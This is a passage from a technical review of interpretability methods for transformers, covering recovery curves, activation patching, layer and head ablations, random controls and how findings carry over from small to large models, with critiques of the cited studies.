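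## What recovery across depth can mean

Compensation for an ablated head is one meaning of "recovery". Researchers also use the word for three kinds of curve plotted against depth.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | What counts as recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Onset curve | The layer where an ablation begins | The model performs better the later the ablation begins |
| Similarity curve | The layer at which the researcher compares two runs | The damaged run's activations grow more like the clean run's |
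| Restoration curve | The layer where clean activations replace those of a damaged run | The clean run's output returns |

The same event can make some of these curves rise and others fall. Suppose a 32-layer model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the last token reads the landmark from its earlier position only at layer 12. Noise in the landmark's state prevents the correct answer only if it starts before layer 12, so the onset curve rises there. If the damaged prompt is "The Louvre is in", the two runs are identical at the last token until layer 12 and differ from then on, so the similarity curve falls. Copying the landmark's clean state into the damaged run restores "Rome" only before layer 12, so the restoration curve for that position also falls, while the one for the last token rises.

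### When performance returns as the ablation begins later

The freeze and noise sweeps of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz are onset curves. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted a more targeted onset curve in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They gave models text one character at a time, although the models were trained on words and pieces of words. On four question-answering tests, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 to 7.8 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36.

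The models partly rebuild the words internally. For each word, Yang and colleagues took its direction in the unembedding matrix and subtracted it from the states of the word's characters, from a chosen layer to the last. Starting in the early layers greatly reduced accuracy, and starting later did little harm. Yet Llama's early layers contained only about a quarter of the words, while its later layers contained most of them. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had already used the words by the later layers.

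Other explanations fit a curve of this shape equally well, and each calls for a different follow-up.

| Explanation | Further intervention | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already copied the information elsewhere | Swap the state at the suspected destination with one from another prompt | The answer follows the swapped state |
| Later attention reads the information again from an intact position | Block attention to that position as well | Performance falls |
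| Later components compensate | Hold them at their original outputs | The ablation does more damage |
| The model makes little use of the information at those layers | Let it read the information only at those layers | The answer fails |
| The score mostly reflects the current token and its neighbours | Score only predictions that need the missing information | The recovery disappears |

The last explanation matters most when the score is an average over ordinary text. Vakilian and colleagues found that most confident predictions need fewer than a hundred tokens of context, so a model can lose distant information and still score well.

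Onset curves also tend to rise because an ablation that begins later covers fewer layers. In a 32-layer model, an ablation that begins at layer 2 covers nearly the whole network, while one that begins at layer 30 covers only the top. Performance would therefore climb steadily with later onset even if every layer used the information equally. This makes a sharp step better evidence of a transition than a gradual slope. Ablating a fixed-width window of layers avoids the problem because the number of ablated layers stays the same.

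Yang and colleagues then blocked attention among the characters of the same word in the first five layers. This reduced both the number of words the model rebuilt and its accuracy, which shows where the words form. It doesn't show that the information has left the characters by the later layers. To test that, one could block attention from all other positions to the characters, starting at the layer where the onset curve levels off and continuing through the last layer. If accuracy then fell, the later layers must still have been reading the word from the characters in a form that subtracting one direction had missed. Jiang's refitted probes make this a real possibility.

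### When a damaged run approaches the clean one

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept, such as "recursion", to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at one sentence of the prompt. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between this stream and that of an undisturbed run returned toward 1, and their difference along the added vector shrank exponentially. They conclude that the network actively weakens such disturbances.

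The rising cosine is weak evidence for this, because it can rise even when the disturbance has not weakened. Suppose the clean state has length 10 and the disturbance adds 5 at right angles to it, so the cosine between the clean and disturbed states is 0.89. If later layers then add the same 30 units along the clean direction in both runs, the cosine rises to 0.99 although the disturbance is still 5. The residual stream does grow rapidly with depth, as Csordás and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 70B.

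Growth can't explain why the difference between the runs shrinks along the added vector, but later layers might have rotated the disturbance into other directions without making it smaller. Measuring the length of the whole difference would help distinguish rotation from actual shrinkage, since a pure rotation would leave that length unchanged.

A second experiment by Hahami and colleagues suggests that the model carries the signal elsewhere. They disturbed one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one it was. To see when the answer formed, they used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. At the last token, this gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance. Information about the disturbance built up at the last token over roughly the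 same layers where its original trace faded.

The fading may also be mostly a result of ordinary processing rather than a response to damage. Patrawala and colleagues, who found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other, worked out how a layer of Llama 3.1 8B responds to a small added vector $\Delta$. For certain directions of $\Delta$, the layer's output gains a component $\lambda\Delta$ along the same direction. The stream then contains $(1+\lambda)\Delta$, so $\lambda=-1$ erases the addition and $\lambda=0.5$ enlarges it by half. About 3,000 of the 4,096 values of $\lambda$ were negative, so many disturbances would shrink whether or not they could change the answer. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the fading is general.

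### A dispute over one graph

Similarity curves can also compare a full text with a shortened one. One experiment used them to test whether early layers specialise in nearby words and leave distant text to later layers. The researchers ran a model on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and again on only the last few tokens of each passage. They subtracted the average residual stream over all tokens, because a large shared average makes any two states look alike, and then compared the last token's residual stream in the two runs.

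With five tokens kept, the cosine similarity was highest in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and then roughly levelled off. Even with ten tokens kept, it was usually well below 1. The researchers suggest squaring the cosine to interpret it, so a value of 0.9 means that the runs share roughly 81% of their content.

The similarity might have been high at first only because both runs contain the same current token. To test this, the researchers also tried keeping only that token and a start marker. The similarity was then much lower, even after the first layer, so the early layers must have been using the nearby words.

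A reader objected that the graph showed no specialisation by distance, because the curves for five and ten tokens moved almost exactly together. If the model used tokens up to five places back in one set of layers and tokens six to ten places back in another, the gap between the curves should change with depth. One of the researchers replied that both distances count as nearby. The claim was that early layers attend less to text a hundred tokens back, and parallel curves for five and ten tokens are consistent with that.

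The results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't support it, because testing a claim about text a hundred tokens back requires a curve from a run that keeps more of that text. The ten-token curve even gives some evidence against a strict division between early and late layers. That run lacks only text more than ten tokens back, so a fall in its curve must come from losing that text or from side effects of the cut. Most of the fall came in the first ten layers, so distant text seems to enter early, although later layers can also amplify a small early difference. How much this result counts against the hypothesis depends on where the "early" layers end.

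Truncation can also change how a model uses punctuation. In some models, heads attend to an early full stop or line break when no other token is relevant, and cutting the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one of these default targets. This may explain why punctuation had unusually low similarity, even after the first layer with ten tokens kept. Another possible explanation is that punctuation marks summarise longer stretches of text.

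The reader suggested measuring directly how far back each head attends. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a similar measure, the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, declines with depth. But Csordás and colleagues note that heads might be spreading their attention over more tokens instead of looking further back. A more direct test would leave the text whole, block attention to everything more than ten tokens back in a few layers at a time, and measure in which layers the blocking changes the prediction most.

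### When clean activations restore the output

Restoration patching copies a state from a clean run into a run on a damaged prompt, as in causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced. If $m$ is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the damaged prompt's answer, the normalised recovery is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

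A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. If the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −2 for "The Colosseum is in", the denominator is 6.

| Difference after the patch | Recovery | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.17 | Rome |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | Rome |
| 1 | 0.50 | Paris |
| 5 | 1.17 | Paris |

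The recovery score can fall below 0 or above 1. A quarter of the lost logit difference can return without changing the answer, which in this example flips at one-third. The score also becomes unstable when the corruption has little effect. If the corruption lowers the logit difference only from 4 to 3.8, a chance fluctuation of 0.1 changes the score by 0.5.

A patch can also restore something other than the clean answer. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers. They copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, and a successful patch made the model answer 3. The activations contained the position of the larger number rather than its value. A score based on the logit of 60 would have missed this, so they measured movement toward the number in the patched position.

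The ends of a restoration curve for the whole residual stream are fixed in advance. If the two prompts differ in one token, replacing that token's state before the first layer turns the damaged run into the clean one. Replacing the last token's state after the final layer also restores the output completely, because nothing else feeds into the prediction. We can learn about the model only from the depth and sharpness of the change between these ends. As Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with their "Nobel Peace" example, a late state can already contain the answer even if its layer did nothing to compute it.

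One recommended way to find out how a component influences the output is to patch single paths. Component A might affect the output only through a later component B, or it might affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching whole components doesn't distinguish these cases, but patching single paths can, because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

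A low score is ambiguous as well, because restoring one signal does nothing when the answer needs two. Restoring both together would reveal them.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the researcher damages the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject. Recovery had a clear peak around layer 16 when the researchers damaged the subject with noise, but a much weaker one when they swapped it for another subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model in states it doesn't normally encounter, so part of the recovery may come from undoing that disruption.

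### Models that answer corrupted prompts correctly

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) used all three ideas of recovery to study prompts with missing or altered words. They trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers, but never the last one. The 10-layer model was right 94.9% of the time when 10% of the numbers were replaced with zeros, 67.0% when 30% were, and 22.6% when 50% were.

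Garg and Beck call this restoration "spontaneous" because the models were trained only on undamaged sequences. However, training used 10% dropout, so the models were trained with some internal information missing. A model also doesn't need to reconstruct the damaged entries to answer correctly. If a sequence rises by 2 each time, the model could work out the step from two intact neighbours, add it to the last number, and ignore the damaged entries. Blocking attention to those entries would test this explanation.

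Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the damaged run, separately at the corrupted and uncorrupted positions. They measured the average absolute change in the right answer's logit per position. At layer 0 of the 10-layer model, the effect was about 20 times larger at the corrupted positions than at the uncorrupted ones. By layers 3 to 4, the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of it came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The reversal remained when they left that position out.

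They describe this as a two-phase process of repair, but much of the pattern follows from the fixed ends of a restoration curve. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the corrupted positions, and after the last layer, only the predicting position affects the prediction. A model that passed the damage on without repairing any of it would show a similar shift. Using the absolute value also makes the pattern harder to interpret as repair, because a patch that lowers the right answer's logit counts as much as one that raises it. The depth of the reversal helps show when information moves. Linking the pattern to repair would require comparing signed effects between prompts that the model answered correctly and prompts that it got wrong.

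Next, Garg and Beck looked for heads responsible for the repair. They made four, six or all eight heads attend equally to every available position, one layer at a time. With all eight changed, average accuracy was 95.3%, 65.0% and 22.5% at the three levels of damage above, almost the same as before. They conclude that repair draws on what has accumulated in the residual stream, not on a specialised head.

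The experiment shows that no single layer's attention pattern is indispensable at the lowest level of damage, but heads in different layers could still replace one another. The figures are averages over ten choices of layer, so the two-point drop at 30% damage could come from a 20-point drop for one layer and none for the other nine. Changing several layers together would test for substitutes, and repeating the ablation on undamaged sequences would show whether any effect was specific to repair.

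The shift from corrupted to uncorrupted positions also appeared in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, at depths that varied by task. On multiple-choice questions, Garg and Beck corrupted the question but left the options intact, so a model could also sometimes answer using the options and its general knowledge. They acknowledge that knowledge from training may contribute.

The similarity curves don't show a return to the clean state. In the 10-layer model, runs that gave the correct answer kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean run throughout, while failed runs gradually fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the successful runs, the predicting position was never badly damaged, so there was little to repair there. In the pretrained models, successful and failed runs often stayed equally close to the clean run, especially on multiple-choice questions.

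Failed prompts also differed from repaired ones in how well the gradient predicted the corruption's effect. Let $h$ be the clean state at the predicting position, $e$ the change caused by the corruption, and $g$ the answer's logit as a function of the state. Garg and Beck moved the state to $h+\alpha e$ for several values of $\alpha$ up to 1 and compared the actual change in the logit with the change that the gradient predicts, $\alpha\,\nabla g\cdot e$. At $\alpha=0.25$, the prediction was close for both groups. At $\alpha=1$, the errors in the late layers were about 6 to 8 times larger for failed prompts than for repaired ones.

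They attribute this to stronger curvature around failed prompts. The ratio between the groups' errors grew with $\alpha$, and they say a larger displacement alone would not produce that growth. This argument doesn't hold in general. If the errors came only from second-order curvature, both groups' errors would grow as $\alpha^2$ and their ratio would stay constant. The ratio could also grow if every prompt had the same error curve. If that curve were $s^2+s^3$ at distance $s$ from the clean state, failed prompts that moved twice as far as repaired ones would have errors 4.8 times as large at $\alpha=0.25$ and 6 times as large at $\alpha=1$. Comparing failed and repaired prompts whose states had moved equally far would separate displacement from curvature. Even then, nonlinearity might be a consequence of failure, since a prompt counts as failed only if its output changed enough to lose the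 right answer.

### Deleting whole layers

The oldest evidence that transformers recover across depth comes from removing layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity. Similar experiments on image-recognition networks with residual connections gave the same result in 2016.

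Lad and colleagues extended this to GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, using a million tokens of text. They either skipped a layer or swapped it with its neighbour, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Skipping or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

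Lad and colleagues proposed four overlapping stages based on these and other measurements. The model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds features of the text. Starting about halfway through the layers, many components jointly turn those features into predictions, and the final layers sharpen the predictions by suppressing unlikely tokens. The researchers suspect that the middle layers act as an ensemble, so losing one member changes little.

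Deletion by itself can't show that, because a harmless deletion could also mean that the layer contributed little or that later layers compensated, as in the Hydra effect. Deleting one layer also removes a smaller share of a deeper model, which may help explain why Lad and colleagues found deeper models more robust.

The robustness of the middle layers doesn't extend to every task. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed single layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On trivia questions, zeroing the most important layer reduced performance by 10% to 30%. On mathematics problems, zeroing layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, reduced it by 60% to 80%. The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained further in three different ways.

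Longer answers probably account for part of the contrast, since an early error in a calculation can make the later steps wrong. But length alone doesn't explain why the damage is concentrated in so few layers. In Llama, one of these layers is close to where Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last token receives information about the numbers in a sum. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote mostly fluent text, so a test of average next-token prediction could easily have missed the damage.

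### Whether later layers compute anything new

Csordás and colleagues measured how much later layers depend on a deleted one. They skipped layer $s$ and computed the relative change in what each later layer $l$ writes to the residual stream:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|},$$

where $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ in the intact run and $\bar h_l$ the same stream after the deletion. A value of 0 means that the later layer writes exactly what it would have written anyway. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that even a rarely used dependence would count.

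In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed the outputs of later layers much less than skipping one in the first half, but changed the final prediction about as much. Together, these two results are more informative than a deletion curve. The upper layers must be in use, because skipping one changes the prediction, and there is little sign of compensation, because the outputs of later layers barely change. The upper layers seem to make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction.

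Other measurements changed at about the same depth. Layers in most of the first half tended to oppose the existing content of the residual stream, while those in the second half tended to reinforce it and made smaller contributions relative to the stream's size. Logit lens predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction around the middle.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines next-token probabilities and does not build new intermediate results. This refinement can still change which word the model predicts. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common words, which later layers replace with words that suit the context.

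Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation by training linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from a layer at the same relative depth. They infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. The result supports a similar order of processing, but it is weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new. The maps' error is measured relative to the length of the whole activation vector, so a map can score well by matching the largest shared features while missing a small feature that only the larger model computes.

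They also found no sign that harder problems use more layers, in tests with 20 examples for each level of difficulty. In an arithmetic example in Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's state at a time with an average. The tokens mattered until the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards, and later steps of the calculation did not use later layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly found that the share of layers that models used effectively stayed about the same across model sizes and levels of difficulty, and that training Qwen 2.5 models on the outputs of a reasoning model did not noticeably raise it.

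Transformers can learn to vary their depth of processing, though. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, the models used deeper layers for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task about relations between people or things. Models that had to preserve their general language ability showed only limited adaptation. Less constrained models used more layers to combine information and arrived at plausible answers earlier on easier problems.

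## Where ablations of small models mislead

Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch can use their depth differently from large pretrained ones. Yet many ablation results come only from small models, including toy transformers with two to four layers trained on an artificial task, and small language models such as GPT-2 small and the smallest Pythias.

Researchers use small models mainly because they need far less compute, both for ablating every head and for retraining. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 50 copies of each of their models with two, four and eight layers, but only five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared nine public versions of Pythia-14M, which differ only in their random seed, at all 154 training checkpoints. Toy tasks also have a known solution,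 so a researcher can check whether an ablation gives the right answer.

### Heads that matter only together

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each layer has four heads and an MLP, so a model has 20 components. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and then by how much accuracy fell when each component's output was replaced with its mean. On reversal, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. On sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 on reversal and 0.34 on sorting.

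Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. On a sorting task, removing one bloat lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, but removing all of a model's bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Someone who ablated only one component at a time would have underestimated the group's importance.

The paper overstates the interaction when it describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single ablations predict. It divides the joint damage by the average damage from *one* component, but if the effects were additive, the joint damage would equal their sum. Ye counted 35 bloat heads across the ten sorting models, or about 3.5 per model, so the sum would be roughly 11 points and the joint damage about four times that. Selection also widens the gap, because a component qualifies as a bloat only if its single effect ranks low.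 The results also varied greatly between runs. In one, the damage was 9 points singly and 14 jointly. In another, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

The low correlation on sorting needs careful interpretation too. With only 20 components, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.23, so the run at −0.18 is no evidence that gradients tend to rank components in reverse order. Ye also uses weight gradients, whereas attribution patching uses activation gradients.

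Ye did not remove random groups of the same size for comparison, and 3.5 heads are more than a fifth of the 16 in the model. Xu (2026) included such a control in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters on simple stories, some of which state a code word and later ask for it. In one training run, four of the 16 heads in the first layer attended strongly to the code word.

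| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Head 3 | 83.1% |
| Head 6 | 80.7% |
| Head 14 | 77.2% |
| Head 15 | 59.6% |
| All four | 15.1% |
| Four other heads | 84.7% |

The single losses add up to 36.6 points, but the joint loss is 69.2, so here the interaction roughly doubles the damage. The last row shows that removing four heads from this layer isn't harmful in itself. A joint ablation with a matched control takes only two more runs than a sweep over single heads.

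### Variation between seeds and between controls

Xu trained the same model six times with different random seeds. All six learned to retrieve the code word, but Xu's screening method located the relevant heads in the first layer of one model and in the last three layers of the other five. In one of those five, removing the four late heads the method picked reduced accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 51.8%.

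Xu then removed heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of that model's first layer, the ones that mattered in the first model, and accuracy fell to 25.1%. Xu concludes that both models use these heads. However, head numbering is arbitrary from one training run to the next, and the randomly chosen control heads came only from late layers. Removing any four heads from the first layer might have lowered this model's accuracy as much.

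Bali and colleagues measured how much heads vary between copies of a model. For each head, they found the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, and averaged that similarity over all copies to get the head's stability. In an eight-layer model, stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and stability also fell as prompts got longer. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps weights small, made heads more stable with almost no change in performance. The residual stream varied less than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

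A claim about "head 3 in layer 5" applies to one set of weights. To test whether models contain a head with a certain function, researchers can examine several copies with different weights, but they have to find the head separately in each one.

Copies can also differ in whether they learn the intended method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained ten four-layer transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a token from the context or answer from a memorised table. Seven of the ten learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing the attention heads of the last three layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs of those layers impaired the memorised answers but not copying. The researchers used only these six in further tests, because the seventh solved the task without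 separating the two rules in the expected way.

Choosing control heads at random also adds noise. Xu tested Pythia 1B on sequences in which a random pair of tokens appears once and then its first token appears again, so the model should predict the second. The intact model was right 4.05% of the time. As a control for removing 11 induction heads, Xu removed a random set of heads from the same layers, and accuracy rose to 36.05%. Eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%. Xu tried several explanations for the jump, but none held up.

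In two other models with about a billion active parameters, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the first random set was much more typical. Xu considers one draw adequate when the control has a small effect, and recommends at least five when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction. But a small effect in one draw doesn't show that the next draw's effect will also be small, so several draws are a better default. Repeating the rest of the experiment with the same control doesn't replace the extra draws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fine-tuned a model with three seeds but used the same random control subspace each time, and acknowledges that this is only one draw from the distribution of controls.

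### Floors and ceilings

Small models often fail a task completely or solve it perfectly, and accuracy can then hide an ablation's effect. To avoid this, Ye tested each model on lists longer than those in training, at a length where it got between 20% and 75% of the lists entirely right. Different models were therefore tested on lists of different lengths, and one reversal model was excluded because it had no such length. The joint ablation still reduced two of the ten sorting models to zero accuracy, so accuracy may understate the damage to them.

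In Xu's induction test, low baseline accuracy left little room for ablation to reduce it. OLMo 1B was right on 20 of 2,000 sequences (1.00%), and removing three induction heads lowered this to one (0.05%). The 95% drop therefore rests on 19 sequences. In OLMoE, removing four induction heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers also reduced it to 1.30%, so most of the loss was not specific to the chosen heads.

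On ordinary text, removing OLMoE's induction heads lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much as the random control did, and lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much. These results are stronger evidence that the heads matter than the results on artificial sequences.

### Width and the strength of a random control

When researchers remove a subspace of $k$ dimensions from the residual stream, they usually compare the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. How harsh this control is depends on the width $d$ of the stream. Let $P$ be the projection onto a random subspace. No direction is more likely than another, and the trace of $P$ is always $k$, so the average of $P$ over all orientations is $(k/d)\,I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For any activation $h$, therefore,

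$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ph\|^2 = \frac{k}{d}\,\|h\|^2 .$$

The table applies this to the removal of 32 random dimensions. The third column gives the factor by which normalisation enlarges the remaining coordinates, which is about $1/\sqrt{1-k/d}$.

| Width of the stream | Share of squared length removed | Enlargement of the rest | Dimensions needed to remove 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25% | 15% | 32 |
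| 768 | 4.2% | 2.2% | 192 |
| 4,096 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1,024 |

These are averages. Ablating a single random subspace will remove close to the average amount if the activations vary about equally in all directions, but can remove noticeably more or less if most of the variation lies along a few directions.

Ablating a 32-dimensional control therefore badly damages a toy model but barely affects a large one. In the toy model, this can make a real effect look like general damage. In the large one, ablating almost any subspace that the model uses will do more harm than ablating the control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges this problem in its own test, which used a stream of 5,120 dimensions. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the chosen one but carried a much smaller share of the stream, so the comparison can't show whether the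 result depends on that particular subspace or only on ablating one that the model measurably uses.

The same arithmetic distorts comparisons between models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removed directions for 17 concepts in 29 models and divided the effect of each removal by the effect of removing a random direction. The ratio grew almost exactly in proportion to width, with a slope of 1.015 on logarithmic axes. A model four times as wide would therefore tend to have a ratio four times as high, even if its concept direction mattered no more.

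The damage from an ablation depends on more than the share of the residual stream it removes. Removing a large random subspace from Jiang's small transformer did little damage on parity, but on brackets the random control began to do more damage beyond about 32 dimensions. Jiang therefore reports the effects of the chosen and random subspaces at every size. Matching the control to the chosen subspace's variance, as Jiang did for single directions, would solve most of this problem in wide models.

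### The first MLP of GPT-2 small

Some components are so basic that ablating them breaks nearly every task. When Wang and colleagues removed the first MLP of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the logit difference changed sign, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Removing all 11 later MLPs together had about the same effect, with a logit difference of −1.1. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the first MLP specifically helps identify the indirect object.

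The first MLP probably just identifies the words in the sentence for the later layers. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each token's embedding from the residual stream immediately after the first MLP adds its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents went from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. The later layers hardly need the original embedding because the MLP's output already identifies the token. Ablating this MLP is therefore close to deleting every word from the prompt.

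One possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits. The raw embedding of "Mary" then tends to raise the logit of "Mary", which is rarely the right next word, so the model may benefit from re-encoding the token's identity. This can't explain fragile first layers in general, because Pythia models have separate matrices, and Lad and colleagues found that skipping the first layer was catastrophic in them too.

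The pattern extends to the larger GPT-2 Medium. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced each MLP in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium with its best linear fit. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLP in any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6% to 2.5%, and replacing the last one raised it by 12.3%. Replacing the first MLP was catastrophic in both models. This fits the idea that the first MLP acts as an extended embedding, since a linear map cannot assign an arbitrary new vector to each of 50,000 tokens.

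McDougall and colleagues handle the problem by defining an "effective embedding". They run each token through the embedding and the first MLP with attention ablated, so the result depends only on that token, and use it as the starting point for later components. A simpler precaution in an ordinary ablation study is to measure the effect of the same ablation on an unrelated task. If the damage is as bad there, it is weak evidence about the original task.

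### Information that a model keeps but does not need

Researchers can compute every relevant variable in a toy task, but a variable they find in the activations may not be part of the model's method. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether it is, using transformers with two layers and one head per layer. The models completed strings with at least 20 kinds of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

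Linear probes could recover a position's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure from the residual stream. Yet removing either the directions for depth or a small subspace for distance barely affected accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the correct opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

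Two details weaken the conclusion that depth and distance are irrelevant. The intact base models scored 98% to 100%, so their confidence could have fallen a lot before their accuracy dropped. Sharma and colleagues also found, by intervening on queries and keys, that the same directions help determine where the second layer attends. The model may use depth and distance without depending on the directions that the probes found. A probe refitted after the ablation would show whether the ablation had erased the variables.

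In a 2026 experiment, small transformers learned to predict sequences from a random process with hidden states. A coin flip influenced the process for a while and then became irrelevant to everything that followed. The residual stream still contained the result of the flip long afterwards. Removing it then, along the difference in means, did not change the accuracy of the predictions, whereas the same ablation while the coin still mattered sharply increased the loss.

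The second ablation makes the first one informative by showing that the method can detect a dependence when one exists. Because the process is known, we also know that no predictor could gain anything from the obsolete flip. In a language model, nobody knows in advance which facts have become obsolete, and the same null result could mean that later layers recovered the missing fact from elsewhere.

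The researcher had expected a narrower residual stream to make the model lose information about the coin. Narrowing alone did not do this, probably because attention could derive the result again from the earlier context. The narrower models lost information, starting with the oldest, only when they had to handle many coins. Wide models have more room for unused information, so a successful probe is probably even weaker evidence of use in a large model than in a toy one.

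### Which findings carry over to larger models

Bayat Makou and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of ablations across model sizes, studying copying in five Pythia models. Each prompt repeats five words from earlier in the text, and the model must give the word that followed them the first time. An automatic method used resample ablation to remove connections one at a time, as long as the output barely changed. The researchers ran it three times on each of five kinds of input, four with words of different frequencies and one mixed, which gave 15 circuits per model. They then kept only each circuit's connections and ablated all the others.

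In the table, the core is the set of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five kinds of input.

| Model | Connections kept | Circuit accuracy, resample | Accuracy, zero ablation | Share of circuit accuracy from the core alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 42% | 13–61% | 71% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 92% | 2–25% | 67% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 96% | at most 2% | 53% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 93% | at most 2% | 45% |
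| 1.4B | 2.8% | 88% | at most 2% | 14% |

After zero ablation, the smallest model could still copy some words, but the three largest could copy almost none. Testing only Pythia-70M would have given little warning of this. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the collapse to the unnatural activations caused by zeroing so many connections at once. The number of connections can't be the whole explanation, because the 160M and 1B models have similar totals (about 11,500 and 10,000) and kept similar shares of them, yet only the smaller one retained noticeable accuracy. The method for selecting connections may also contribute, since it used resampled values and could drop any connection that supplied only a constant.

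Under mean ablation, the circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy across the five models. Zero ablation also did much less damage when the researchers preserved every outgoing connection of the selected components, and the three largest models then kept 35% to 90% accuracy.

The last column of the table shows a second difference. In Pythia-70M, the connections common to all five kinds of input accounted for most of the circuits' performance, and about 70% of a circuit's connections recurred in all three runs on the same kind of input. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% recurred, although the resulting circuits worked equally well on one another's data. Results from a small model can therefore suggest that a task has one definite circuit, when larger models seem to have many interchangeable ones.

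Pythia-70M's circuits were smaller for rare words than for common words, the reverse of the pattern in the four larger models. It also copied only 30% to 67% of words correctly, compared with at least 93% for the others, so it was hardly performing the same task. Pooling the models would not have helped, because the share of connections in the core correlated at 0.96 with circuit size across all models but at 0.01 on average within a single model.

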